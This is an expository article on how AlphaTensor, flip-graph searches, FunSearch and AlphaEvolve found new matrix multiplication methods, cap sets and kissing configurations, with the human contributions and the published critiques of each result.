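To multiply two 2 × 2 matrices *A* and *B* in the usual way, you compute each of the four entries of the answer *C* as a sum of two products, such as *c*₁₁ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₁ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₁. That takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

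$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_5&=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
m_2&=(a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6&=(a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_3&=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7&=(a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
m_4&=a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}) & &
\end{aligned}$$

The entries of *C* are then sums and differences of these products:

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11}&=m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12}&=m_3+m_5\\
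c_{21}&=m_2+m_4 & c_{22}&=m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
\end{aligned}$$

For example, *m*₃ + *m*₅ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ − *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, and the two middle terms cancel to leave the correct value of *c*₁₂.

Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so Strassen's method multiplies two of them using seven block products of seven multiplications each, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. If you keep dividing larger matrices in this way, the work for *N* × *N* matrices grows roughly as *N*^2.81 instead of *N*³.

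Finding such methods by computer requires a more uniform description of matrix multiplication. For 2 × 2 matrices with *C* = *AB*, this is a 4 × 4 × 4 table, or tensor, with one row for each entry of *A*, one column for each entry of *B* and one layer for each entry of *C*. A cell contains a 1 if the product of its entries from *A* and *B* is one of the terms added to give its entry of *C*, and a 0 otherwise. The tensor contains eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the usual method.

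One multiplication of Strassen's kind corresponds to a simple tensor made from three lists of numbers, *u*, *v* and *w*. The first list gives the combination of entries from *A*, the second gives the combination from *B*, and the third gives the weights with which the product enters *C*. The number in each cell is the product of one number from each list. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, the product *m*₃ has

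$$u=(1,0,0,0),\qquad v=(0,1,0,-1),\qquad w=(0,1,0,1).$$

This term has four nonzero cells. Only one of them, for *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ in *c*₁₂, belongs in the multiplication tensor, and Strassen's other terms cancel the rest.

A multiplication method with *R* products is therefore equivalent to splitting the tensor into *R* simple terms. The smallest possible *R* is the tensor's rank, so any explicit method gives an upper bound on the rank. The rank of a matrix is easy to compute, but no efficient method is known for tensors. Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that six products are not enough for 2 × 2 matrices. For 3 × 3 matrices, the best known method uses 23 products, and mathematicians have only ruled out 18 or fewer.

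### AlphaTensor's game

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the splitting problem into a one-player game, whereas PackingStar's game has two players. The game starts with the multiplication tensor. In each move, the player chooses three lists, *u*, *v* and *w*, and subtracts the corresponding term from what remains. The game ends when every cell is zero. The chosen terms then add up to the original tensor, so any finished game gives a correct multiplication method, with one product per move.

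The player receives a reward of −1 for each move, so shorter games score higher. If a remainder is left at the move limit, the player receives an extra penalty based on an upper bound on the number of terms needed to express it.

The game has far too many possible moves to try each one. In the 4 × 4 game with entries 0 and 1, each of the three lists has 16 entries, so there are 2⁴⁸ possible moves, or about 281 trillion. AlphaTensor's neural network proposes a sample of moves and estimates how many more moves it will take to finish from a given position. A tree search uses these estimates to look ahead.

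Splitting a tensor into terms is hard, but adding up randomly chosen terms produces a tensor with a known solution. Fawzi and colleagues made five million such examples and trained the network to reproduce their solutions while it also learned from its own games. This combination worked much better than either kind of training alone. They also rewrote the target tensor in about 100,000 coordinate systems, because a solution in any of them converts back into a solution of the original. One network handled all matrix sizes up to 5 × 5. Training took about a week, with 1,600 processes playing games and 64 cores of Google's AI chips updating the network.

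AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 products in arithmetic modulo 2. Nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 products in this setting for half a century. Arithmetic modulo 2 has only the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, so every number is its own negative and unwanted products cancel whenever they occur an even number of times. Checking the method means adding up 47 terms and comparing 4,096 cells, with no rounding.

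In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for several products involving rectangular matrices, for example from 80 to 76 for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix. It did not get below 49 for 4 × 4 matrices.

### Flip graphs: a random walk instead of learning

Within a month of AlphaTensor's publication, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) gave another 47-product method for 4 × 4 matrices and reduced AlphaTensor's 96 products for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 to 95. Their paper, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in $\mathbb{Z}_2^{5\times5}$*, takes its name from the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors.

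They explained how in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022). Write *u* ⊗ *v* ⊗ *w* for the term made from three lists. If two terms of a correct method have the same first list, it is possible to rewrite them without changing their sum:

$$u\otimes v\otimes w+u\otimes v'\otimes w' = u\otimes(v+v')\otimes w+u\otimes v'\otimes(w'-w).$$

This is a flip. It turns one correct method into another with the same number of products. After enough flips, two terms may happen to share two lists, and then they merge into one:

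$$u\otimes v\otimes w+u\otimes v\otimes w' = u\otimes v\otimes(w+w').$$

Each merger saves a product. The flip graph has a vertex for every multiplication method (methods that differ only by a symmetry count as one) and an edge for every flip or merger. The search is a random walk on this graph, with no neural network or training. It starts from the usual method, flips terms at random, and merges terms whenever it can. For larger matrices, the program keeps a pool of up to 20,000 methods with the same number of products and starts new walks from them. Kauers and Moosbauer worked modulo 2, where there are fewer possible lists, so two terms are more likely to share one.

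They then tried to convert each method to ordinary arithmetic by extending it from modulo 2 to modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on until they could recover whole-number or fractional coefficients. This worked for a 97-product method for 5 × 5 matrices, one product fewer than the record. It failed at the first step for all of the more than 100,000 methods with 47 products, so AlphaTensor's well-known 47-product result may depend on a peculiarity of arithmetic modulo 2.

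For 4 × 4 matrices, the random walk started from the usual 64-product method and reached 47 products without help from AlphaTensor. For 5 × 5 matrices, walks from the usual method got no lower than 97 products, but walks from AlphaTensor's 96-product method reached 95 within seconds. AlphaTensor had found a part of the graph that this simpler search could not reach by itself.

Later versions no longer needed that starting point. *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole, 2025) restricted the walk to symmetric methods, which makes the graph much smaller, and reached 93 products for 5 × 5 matrices. Also in 2025, AlphaEvolve reduced the number of products for 4 × 4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic from 49 to 48, with a method that needs complex numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*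 (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) transformed that method into one with rational coefficients. The current figures in the last two rows below come from *The Endless Exam* (2026), which tests AI models on open construction problems.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Flip graphs, 2022 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 5 × 5 | modulo 2 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
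| 4 × 4 | ordinary | 49 | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 | ordinary | 64 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| 5 × 5 | ordinary | 98 | 98 | 97 | 93 |

Only the 47-product result still stands, and it is now easy to reproduce. In *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*, Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) ran a flip-graph search on a single graphics chip. Starting from the usual method, the search found a 47-product method in all ten runs, in about 40 seconds on average, so the problem did not require a learned model. AlphaTensor trained for a week, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because it was working on many matrix sizes at once, on older hardware, and before anyone knew that 47 was possible.

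(The small improvements for 5 × 5 matrices also matter less in practice than they might seem to. Applied repeatedly to ever larger matrices, a 5 × 5 method needs 91 products or fewer to beat Strassen's. The 47-product method does beat it, but only modulo 2.)

### Cap sets and FunSearch

The main problem studied with FunSearch concerns cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line. The points belong to a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic is modulo 3, so 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their sum is zero in every coordinate, or equivalently, when their three values in each coordinate are all the same or all different.

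In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and

$$\{(0,0),\ (0,1),\ (1,0),\ (1,1)\}$$

is a cap set. No fifth point fits. For example, (2, 2) is on a line with (0, 0) and (1, 1), since 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, which is 0 modulo 3. The other four points are blocked in the same way, and no other choice of points does better, so the maximum is 4. The maximum is 9 in three dimensions, 20 in four, 45 in five and 112 in six. Nobody knows the exact value in any higher dimension.

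In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) wrote a short greedy program that builds a cap set. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch used a language model to evolve only the priority function, which assigns a number to every point. The program outputs a valid cap set whatever the function, and the size of that set is the function's score.

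The search began with a function that gives every point the same priority. If ties go to the point that comes first in dictionary order, the greedy program selects all the points whose coordinates are 0 or 1. In two dimensions this is the set above, which is the best possible. In eight dimensions it has 2⁸ = 256 points, far fewer than the best set, so the priority function matters a great deal there.

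In each round, FunSearch gives the language model two earlier functions, with the lower-scoring one first, and prompts it to write the next version. It runs the new function, discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it with its score. Short, high-scoring functions are more likely to serve as examples later. To keep the search from settling on one idea too soon, FunSearch develops several separate populations of functions. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the populations and restarts each with a good function from one of the surviving populations. The language model never changes, unlike AlphaTensor's network. The team used a fast commercial model for writing code and drew about a million samples from it. They describe the model as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas".

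In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. (This 496 is unrelated to PackingStar's sets of 496 Leech vectors.) Only four of 140 runs reached 512 points.

### A bound for all dimensions

Mathematicians care even more about how fast the maximum size of a cap set grows with dimension. If *c*ₙ is the maximum size in *n* dimensions, then *c*ₙ^(1/*n*) approaches a limit, *C*, as *n* increases. In the long run, each extra dimension multiplies the maximum size by about *C*. Every cap set gives a lower bound for *C*, because pairing each point of one cap set with each point of another produces a larger cap set. The 112-point cap set in six dimensions shows that *C* is at least 112^(1/6), about 2.196.

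By this measure the new set is worse than the old one, since 512^(1/8) is only about 2.181. To improve the bound, FunSearch had to look for an admissible set instead. This is a list of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 that describes how to combine small cap sets into a much larger one. Each vector has the same number of nonzero entries, and no two vectors have them in exactly the same set of positions. For any three vectors, there must also be a coordinate where their values are 0, 1 and 2, or where exactly two of them are 0. The vectors (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are a small example, because the first coordinate takes all three values.

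The previous bound, 2.2180, came from admissible sets found with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no constraints. FunSearch used the same greedy approach as before and found a full admissible set with 12 coordinates and seven nonzero entries per vector, which raised the bound to 2.2184. Every run of the search beat the previous bound.

The researchers then read the program and saw that its priority function treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They confirmed that the admissible set stays the same when the coordinates within any one group rotate, so they limited the search to sets with that kind of symmetry. There are far fewer of these, so FunSearch could handle more coordinates. It found a full set with 15 coordinates, which gives 2.2194, and then a partial set of 237,984 vectors with 24 coordinates, which gives 2.2202. Most of the gain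 from 2.2180 to 2.2202 therefore depended on people noticing a pattern in the code and narrowing the search.

The lower bound has since risen well past FunSearch's. *\(X\)-evolve* (2025) also used a language model and found a larger admissible set, which raised the bound to 2.2203. Naslund then announced a bound of 2.22175, and in November 2026 Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, proved that *C* is greater than 2.2292. Earlier constructions used building blocks that contained no lines. Lu allows seven-dimensional blocks that contain lines and attaches a record of choices to each point. Any three points on a line must have identical records, and Lu fills the remaining coordinates with cap sets so that the three points would have to coincide. The total gain since FunSearch is about 0.009, four times what FunSearch added. The best upper bound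 is still much higher, at 2.7551. Jordan Ellenberg, who proved it with Dion Gijswijt, also co-wrote the FunSearch paper.

### What the 512-point program revealed

The program for the eight-dimensional cap set was also readable. Its priority function checks whether the same value appears at matching positions counted from the two ends of the vector. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this to write out an explicit construction by hand, and noticed similarities to the Hill cap, the 112-point cap set in six dimensions.

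Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, found the exact connection. Write the coordinate values as −1, 0 and 1, so that 2 becomes −1. The Hill cap does not change when two of its coordinates switch sign together. In 16 of its points both coordinates are 0. The other 96 form 48 pairs, with each point in a pair turning into the other when the signs switch. Now replace those two coordinates with four new ones. There is room for eight copies of each of the 16 points and eight points in place of each pair:

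$$8\times16+8\times48=512.$$

No three of the new points lie on a line, because that would require a line in the Hill cap, which contains none. These points form FunSearch's set, up to a change of coordinates.

Holden also used the same procedure to turn the best known seven-dimensional cap set, with 236 points, into a nine-dimensional one with 1,104 points, beating the previous record of 1,082. The new set has three layers, and each outer layer is a copy of FunSearch's 512 points. Holden used OpenAI's Codex for some of the exploration and coding. In eight dimensions, 512 was still the record in November 2026.

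A month after FunSearch appeared, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024) that the excitement was unwarranted. He wrote that FunSearch's "contribution to mathematics is not unusually great" and that the technique did not look especially promising. His doubt about the technique now looks mistaken, given what AlphaEvolve has done with the same basic approach. His assessment of the mathematics was more reasonable, since FunSearch's asymptotic bound was a modest improvement that others soon surpassed, although the 512-point set turned out to be more useful than its size suggested.

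### What people supplied and what came out

Both systems started from formulations that mathematicians had developed over decades. AlphaTensor's researchers also fixed the numbers allowed in the lists, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that this could exclude good methods. For example, AlphaTensor could not have found either of the 48-product methods for 4 × 4 matrices with those settings, because AlphaEvolve's method needs complex numbers and Dumas and Pernet's needs fractions.

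For FunSearch, people wrote the evaluator and the greedy program and supplied the theorem that turns an admissible set into a bound on *C*. Between searches, they also recognised the symmetry and restricted the next search to it.

AlphaTensor output its 47-product method directly, as 2,256 zeros and ones. Anyone can check them but would learn very little from them alone. PackingStar's tables of cosines are similar. FunSearch instead produced a program of a few lines that generates the more than five million numbers in its largest admissible set.

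A readable program may not work beyond the case it was written for. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) describes using FunSearch on a problem about permutations, for roughly 10 dollars in model calls, and reports that programs evolved for particular cases tend not to generalise well. But people can sometimes find a general rule in lists of numbers. AlphaTensor also searched for ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which swapping rows and columns reverses every sign. Fawzi and colleagues saw a pattern in its solutions for sizes 3 to 6 and proved that it works for every size *n*. The method takes (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2)/2 multiplications, which for large *n* is about half as many as the best earlier methods took.

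## AlphaEvolve: how it works and its kissing number in dimension 11

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. Like FunSearch, it uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score well. But its best-known mathematical results are long lists of numbers, like AlphaTensor's, because it usually evolves a program that searches for an object, and the object is the result. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes the system and its first discoveries, including a kissing arrangement of 593 spheres in dimension 11 and a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 products.

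### The loop

A person starts a run by supplying a program and an evaluator. Comments in the program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting blocks have to run, but they can be as simple as a function that returns a constant. The evaluator returns one or more scores, and higher is better. In a search for large graphs with some property, for example, it would run the program to get a graph, check the property and return the graph's size.

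The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing changes. The user can add background, such as equations or a relevant paper.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits to the parent. Each edit quotes a piece of the existing code exactly and gives the code that should replace it.
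4. The system applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

The 2025 system used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and produced most of the ideas, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ones. The system could also evolve the instructions in its prompt, with a model suggesting new wording and a separate database storing the suggestions.

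AlphaEvolve combines FunSearch's separate populations with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates by type and keeps the best of each. If the database kept only the highest scorers, the programs would soon all look alike. This combination lets a mediocre program with an unusual approach stay in the database long enough to be useful. Novikov and colleagues also found that optimising several scores at once often improved the one they cared about, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples.

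Their comparison with FunSearch includes these differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors at once |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a better model | none | better results |

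Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls the drop from millions of samples to thousands remarkable and unexpected. Longer evaluations may offset some of that reduction. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating a single program, so 3,000 programs would take 300,000 hours, roughly as many as a million FunSearch evaluations of 20 minutes each. These evaluation times are upper limits, and Novikov and colleagues do not report how much computing their mathematical results needed.

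### Evolving the search instead of the object

For the same problem, users can have AlphaEvolve evolve the object itself as text, a function that builds it from scratch (FunSearch's approach), or a program that searches for it within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues suspect that a function works well for highly symmetric objects, because short code can describe them, and that a search program works well for irregular ones.

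For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves search programs. Each new program gets a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction found by the previous best program. Early programs are good at making large gains from a random start, and later ones at fine-tuning a nearly optimal construction.

Running the last program in the chain from a random start might therefore give a much worse result than the record, because the selection favoured programs that improved on earlier programs' results. In contrast, people could read FunSearch's program for the 512-point cap set and work out the construction by hand.

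### What the ablations tested

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, removing or restricting one component of AlphaEvolve at a time to see how much worse it performed. On both tasks, they tested it without evolution, so that every prompt contained the original program, and without the extra background in the prompts. On matrix multiplication, they also tested it without evolving the instructions, with only a single small model, and with edits limited to one function instead of the whole file. They ran each version three times and plotted its average score against the computing budget. They concluded that every component makes a significant difference.

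The comparison without evolution is probably the most informative. The language model gets the same starting program and a comparable budget, but can't build on its earlier successes. The results are worse, which suggests that AlphaEvolve benefits from feedback and not only from sampling many programs and keeping the best.

The ablations can't show that a language model was necessary, because every version uses one and none is compared with an ordinary optimiser tuned by a competent programmer and given the same computing budget. The scores are also averages over several targets, so they don't show whether a weakened version would still have found 593 spheres.

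### From 592 to 593 spheres

The previous lower bound in dimension 11 was 592, from a 2022 paper by Mikhail Ganzhinov. AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 by finding 593 points with 11 whole-number coordinates each. The points need not all be the same distance from the origin, so they are not themselves the centres of touching spheres, but a short lemma shows that they yield a valid arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one.

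**Lemma.** Let *C* be a finite set of nonzero points in *d* dimensions. If any two distinct points of *C* are at least as far apart as the farthest point of *C* is from the origin, then the kissing number in *d* dimensions is at least |*C*|.

**Proof.** Move each point *x* to 2*x*/|*x*|, which is in the same direction but at distance 2 from the origin. A sphere of radius 1 centred there touches the central one. Two such spheres don't overlap if the cosine of the angle between their directions is at most 1/2, so that is all there is to check. For any two different points *x* and *y* in *C*, the assumption gives

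$$|x|^2+|y|^2-2\langle x,y\rangle = |x-y|^2 \ge \max(|x|^2,|y|^2).$$

Subtracting the larger squared length from |*x*|² + |*y*|² leaves the smaller one, so

$$2\langle x,y\rangle \le \min(|x|^2,|y|^2)\le |x|\,|y|.$$

Dividing by 2|*x*||*y*| shows that the cosine is at most 1/2. ∎

This also follows without algebra. In the triangle formed by the origin, *x* and *y*, the side between *x* and *y* is at least as long as each of the other two. The angle opposite it, at the origin, is therefore at least as large as each of the other two angles, so it must be at least 60°.

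A small case in the plane is

$$(3,0),\quad(1,3),\quad(-2,2),\quad(-2,-2),\quad(1,-3).$$

The largest squared length is 10, and the smallest squared distance is also 10, for example between (1, 3) and (−2, 2). So five pennies fit around a sixth. The proof uses only whole numbers, although moving the points to distance 2 from the origin would introduce square roots.

The same trick fails for six pennies in the plane. There are no gaps between them, so each neighbouring pair would have to form an equilateral triangle with the origin, and no equilateral triangle in the plane has whole-number coordinates at all three corners. (The hexagon does have whole-number coordinates in three dimensions, as shown earlier.) But if every angle in a configuration is strictly greater than 60°, you can always enlarge the configuration and round the coordinates, because the rounding errors eventually become too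 small to bring any angle below 60°.

In AlphaEvolve's configuration, all 593 outer spheres touch the central one, but no two of them touch each other. According to Novikov and colleagues, the greatest length among the configuration's vectors is smaller than the smallest distance between them, so the cosine of the angle between any two is strictly less than 1/2. By contrast, PackingStar's records are built around the Leech lattice and have many exact contacts.

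The certificate is a list of 6,523 whole numbers, and checking it means comparing the 175,528 distances between pairs of points with the greatest distance of any point from the origin. Novikov and colleagues published the coordinates and the checking code in an online notebook. Their paper includes the evolved code for the 4 × 4 matrix problem, but not the program that found the 593 points. They also don't explain how the evaluator scored failed attempts, such as 593 spheres with slight overlaps. That scoring may have mattered a lot, because a count of spheres alone gives a search very little guidance.

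Davis doubts that the result is important. The upper bound is 868, so the extra sphere narrows a gap of 276 by one, or 0.36%. He finds Ganzhinov's approach more interesting and more likely to be fruitful, because it is a general study of symmetric configurations in which dimension 11 gets one paragraph. He seems right about what mathematicians can learn from each result, because a list of points without exact contacts or any known symmetry is hard to generalise.

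AlphaEvolve's result of 593 is a more impressive demonstration of search than adding one sphere to a known arrangement of 592 would be. All the record-breaking runs started from simple or random constructions, so AlphaEvolve had to find the equivalent of the first 592 spheres as well. But AI agents on an open platform have since raised the lower bound to 604, so 593 was not close to the maximum.

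### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 products

AlphaTensor split the multiplication tensor by removing one term at a time, whereas AlphaEvolve's starting program searches for all the terms at once. For 4 × 4 matrices, 48 terms, each made from three lists of 16 entries, give 2,304 unknown numbers. The program, which people wrote, uses a standard gradient method. It fills in the numbers at random, measures how far the sum of the terms is from the multiplication tensor, and repeatedly adjusts every number to reduce the error.

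The usual trouble is that the search gets stuck or settles on untidy decimals that almost work, and an approximate match proves nothing. AlphaEvolve's final program, which took 15 rounds of changes, deals with both. It adds random noise to shake the numbers out of local optima, and it minimises a more complicated quantity:

$$\text{error} + w(t)\,D + \text{a penalty for large entries}.$$

*D* measures how far the entries are from whole numbers and half-integers. Its weight *w*(*t*) starts at zero and rises in waves, so the entries can move freely at first and are then pulled towards exact values. One part of *D* uses the smaller of the errors in an entry's real and imaginary parts, so it vanishes even when only one of the two parts is a half-integer. This looks like a mistake, but the program still succeeded.

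The evaluator ran each program from many random starts on a selection of matrix sizes. It rounded every entry to the nearest whole number or half-integer so that the answer was exact. The score depended on the smallest number of products the program reached and on how many starts reached it. Novikov and colleagues also asked for nearly whole-number solutions in the prompt, so AlphaEvolve's penalty *D* implemented a human suggestion.

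Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved the best known number of multiplications in 14 cases, matched it in 38 and did worse in two. One of the improvements follows from another. Multiplying a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 8 matrix amounts to two 4 × 4 matrix products, each of which takes 48 multiplications, for a total of 96. For sizes above 5 × 5, the programs often ran out of memory.

### Removing the complex numbers

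AlphaEvolve's 48-product method uses the imaginary unit *i*. In early June 2025 Davis pointed out that this could cancel the benefit for ordinary real matrices. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications.

The rational version by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed this objection before the end of the month. It relies on the fact that, for any invertible matrices *U*, *V* and *W*,

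$$(U^{-1}AV)(V^{-1}BW)=U^{-1}(AB)W.$$

You can therefore transform *A* and *B*, multiply the results with the 48-product method, and undo the transformation at the end. The method still needs 48 products because the transformations only combine entries using fixed coefficients, but the coefficients in those products change. For a suitable choice of *U*, *V* and *W*, they are all real.

Dumas and colleagues found such a choice by using the method's symmetries and what they call "educated guesses". The rational 48-product method works in any number system that allows division by 2. The researchers also applied the idea in reverse to Strassen's method, using a transformation that turns the factor *a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂ into *a*₁₁ − *ia*₂₂. Anyone who saw only the transformed version might think that complex numbers were essential.

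The same freedom can reduce rounding errors, which tend to be worse in fast methods than in the usual one. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, chose different transformations and got an error bound that grows with matrix size as *n*^2.386, compared with *n*^2.628 for the first rational version and *n*^2.772 for Strassen's method. They know of no more accurate method among those that are asymptotically faster than the usual one, and their experiments mostly agree. But if the inputs are measured by their largest entry instead of the root of the sum of squares, Strassen's method still has the better bound.

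AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4x4 matrices is not fast in practice. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the MaplePrimes forum, counts 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's original method and 318 in Strassen's, before any streamlining. After streamlining, the first rational version uses 353 additions and simple scalings, while Strassen's method uses 132 additions. Saving one multiplication thus requires more than 200 other operations.

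For large matrices, where you apply the methods repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks, those counts give totals of roughly

$$12\,n^{2.7925}\quad\text{and}\quad 5\,n^{2.8074}.$$

The exponents are so close that the 48-product method needs fewer operations only when *n* is above about 10²⁵. Dumas and colleagues describe more efficient variants, but even those would save operations only on matrices with billions of rows. Other methods already achieve a lower exponent, about 2.3713, but they are completely impractical.

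### Was AlphaEvolve the first to reach 48?

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve "the first method to find a rank-48 algorithm" for 4 × 4 complex matrices, and describe getting below 49 as an open problem for 56 years. The MaplePrimes post objects that Shmuel Winograd had a formula with 48 multiplications in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper. It rests on the identity

$$(a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1)=a_1a_2+a_1b_1+b_2a_2+b_2b_1.$$

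For ordinary numbers *b*₂*a*₂ = *a*₂*b*₂, so the two middle terms are what you need for an entry of the answer. The other two depend only on a row of *A* or only on a column of *B*, so you can compute them once and reuse them. That takes eight products for the rows, eight for the columns and two for each of the 16 entries, or 48 altogether. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46.

But these formulas work only when the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Order does matter when the entries are themselves matrices, so you can't apply the formulas repeatedly to blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this exception in a footnote. Their claim is about methods that decompose the matrix multiplication tensor, so Winograd's formula doesn't contradict it.

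Igor Kaporin's work is a more serious challenge. In November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's announcement, he published a paper on finding complex-valued solutions with nonlinear least squares, a standard numerical technique. Dumas and colleagues note that he announced a similar 48-product result in it. Novikov and colleagues do not cite the paper, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an entry in a collection of open problems, still credits AlphaEvolve with the first 48-product method over the complex numbers.

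Judging by the dates, Kaporin seems to have the better claim to being first, but AlphaEvolve's method has turned out to be more useful. According to Dumas and colleagues, *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) showed that Kaporin's method cannot be rewritten without complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's has a rational form, so the two methods must be different, since a change of coordinates linking them would have given Kaporin's a rational form too. A conventional numerical search apparently reached 48 multiplications without a language model, which is the important point for a comparison of AI systems.

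Nobody has found a method with 47 products that works for complex matrices. Epoch AI lists this as an unsolved problem and thinks 48 is probably not the best possible.

### The same problem with reinforcement learning

AlphaTensor's method uses 47 products, compared with AlphaEvolve's 48, but it works only modulo 2. AlphaEvolve's method can't be used there because it requires division by 2, which equals 0 modulo 2.

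In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor stayed at 49 products. It could use only a few whole numbers as entries, which ruled out both 48-product methods, whereas AlphaEvolve's programs could adjust every entry continuously and round at the end. The comparison therefore reflects the two encodings as much as the difference between reinforcement learning and program search.

AlphaEvolve proved easier to apply to new problems than AlphaTensor, which needs a new game and a newly trained network for each one. AlphaEvolve needs a new starting program and evaluator. Davis, who was sceptical of FunSearch, considers the range of AlphaEvolve's successes one of its most impressive features.

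### What people supplied

The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them. People also wrote the evaluators and, for matrix multiplication, provided a working optimiser, the rounding rule and the request for nearly whole-number entries. They also chose to use complex numbers, which the starting program already generated as its first random values. For some other matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues improved the results further by adding their own ideas to the starting program, but they report that the 4 × 4 result came from a simple starting program.

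How much work this took is less clear. Novikov and colleagues write that their approach often needs less tailoring by experts than traditional methods. Davis asked them to publish how much human time, how many attempts and how much computing the work took, and to list the problems on which AlphaEvolve had found nothing new. It's hard to judge how likely the system is to succeed on another problem without knowing how often it has failed.

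*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, suggests that stating the goal can be a large part of the work. The experts in the study spent many months refining what they asked for, because they often noticed hidden constraints and flaws in the scoring only after seeing some results.

### AlphaEvolve in 2026

Google DeepMind's May 2026 review of the system's first year, *AlphaEvolve*, describes many new applications, a graphical interface and access for business customers, but no redesigned search method. The version Google sells has the same parts as the 2025 version. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the language models, the program database and the component that builds prompts, and the customer supplies the evaluator.

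The models inside the loop can change, however. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* says customers can choose several models and set each one's share of requests. They can also supply background material, which the company's *Context and prompt configuration* recommends keeping below 200,000 tokens (word fragments) because longer prompts lead to worse edits. AlphaEvolve performs better with better models, so two results credited to AlphaEvolve a year apart may come from systems of quite different strength.

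## AlphaEvolve on many problems: from packings to Ramsey numbers

Ernest Davis had asked for a list of the problems on which AlphaEvolve found nothing new, and a November 2025 study partly provided one. Georgiev and colleagues, including Gómez-Serrano and Tao, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and reported on all of them, even those they had tried only briefly. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight.

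This is not a success rate for open problems, because some of the 67 already had complete solutions. Matching a known answer is easier when it appears in the language model's training data. The answer to one solved problem, the Hausdorff–Young inequality, is a bell curve, which AlphaEvolve proposed within a couple of rounds, apparently because the model recognised the inequality.

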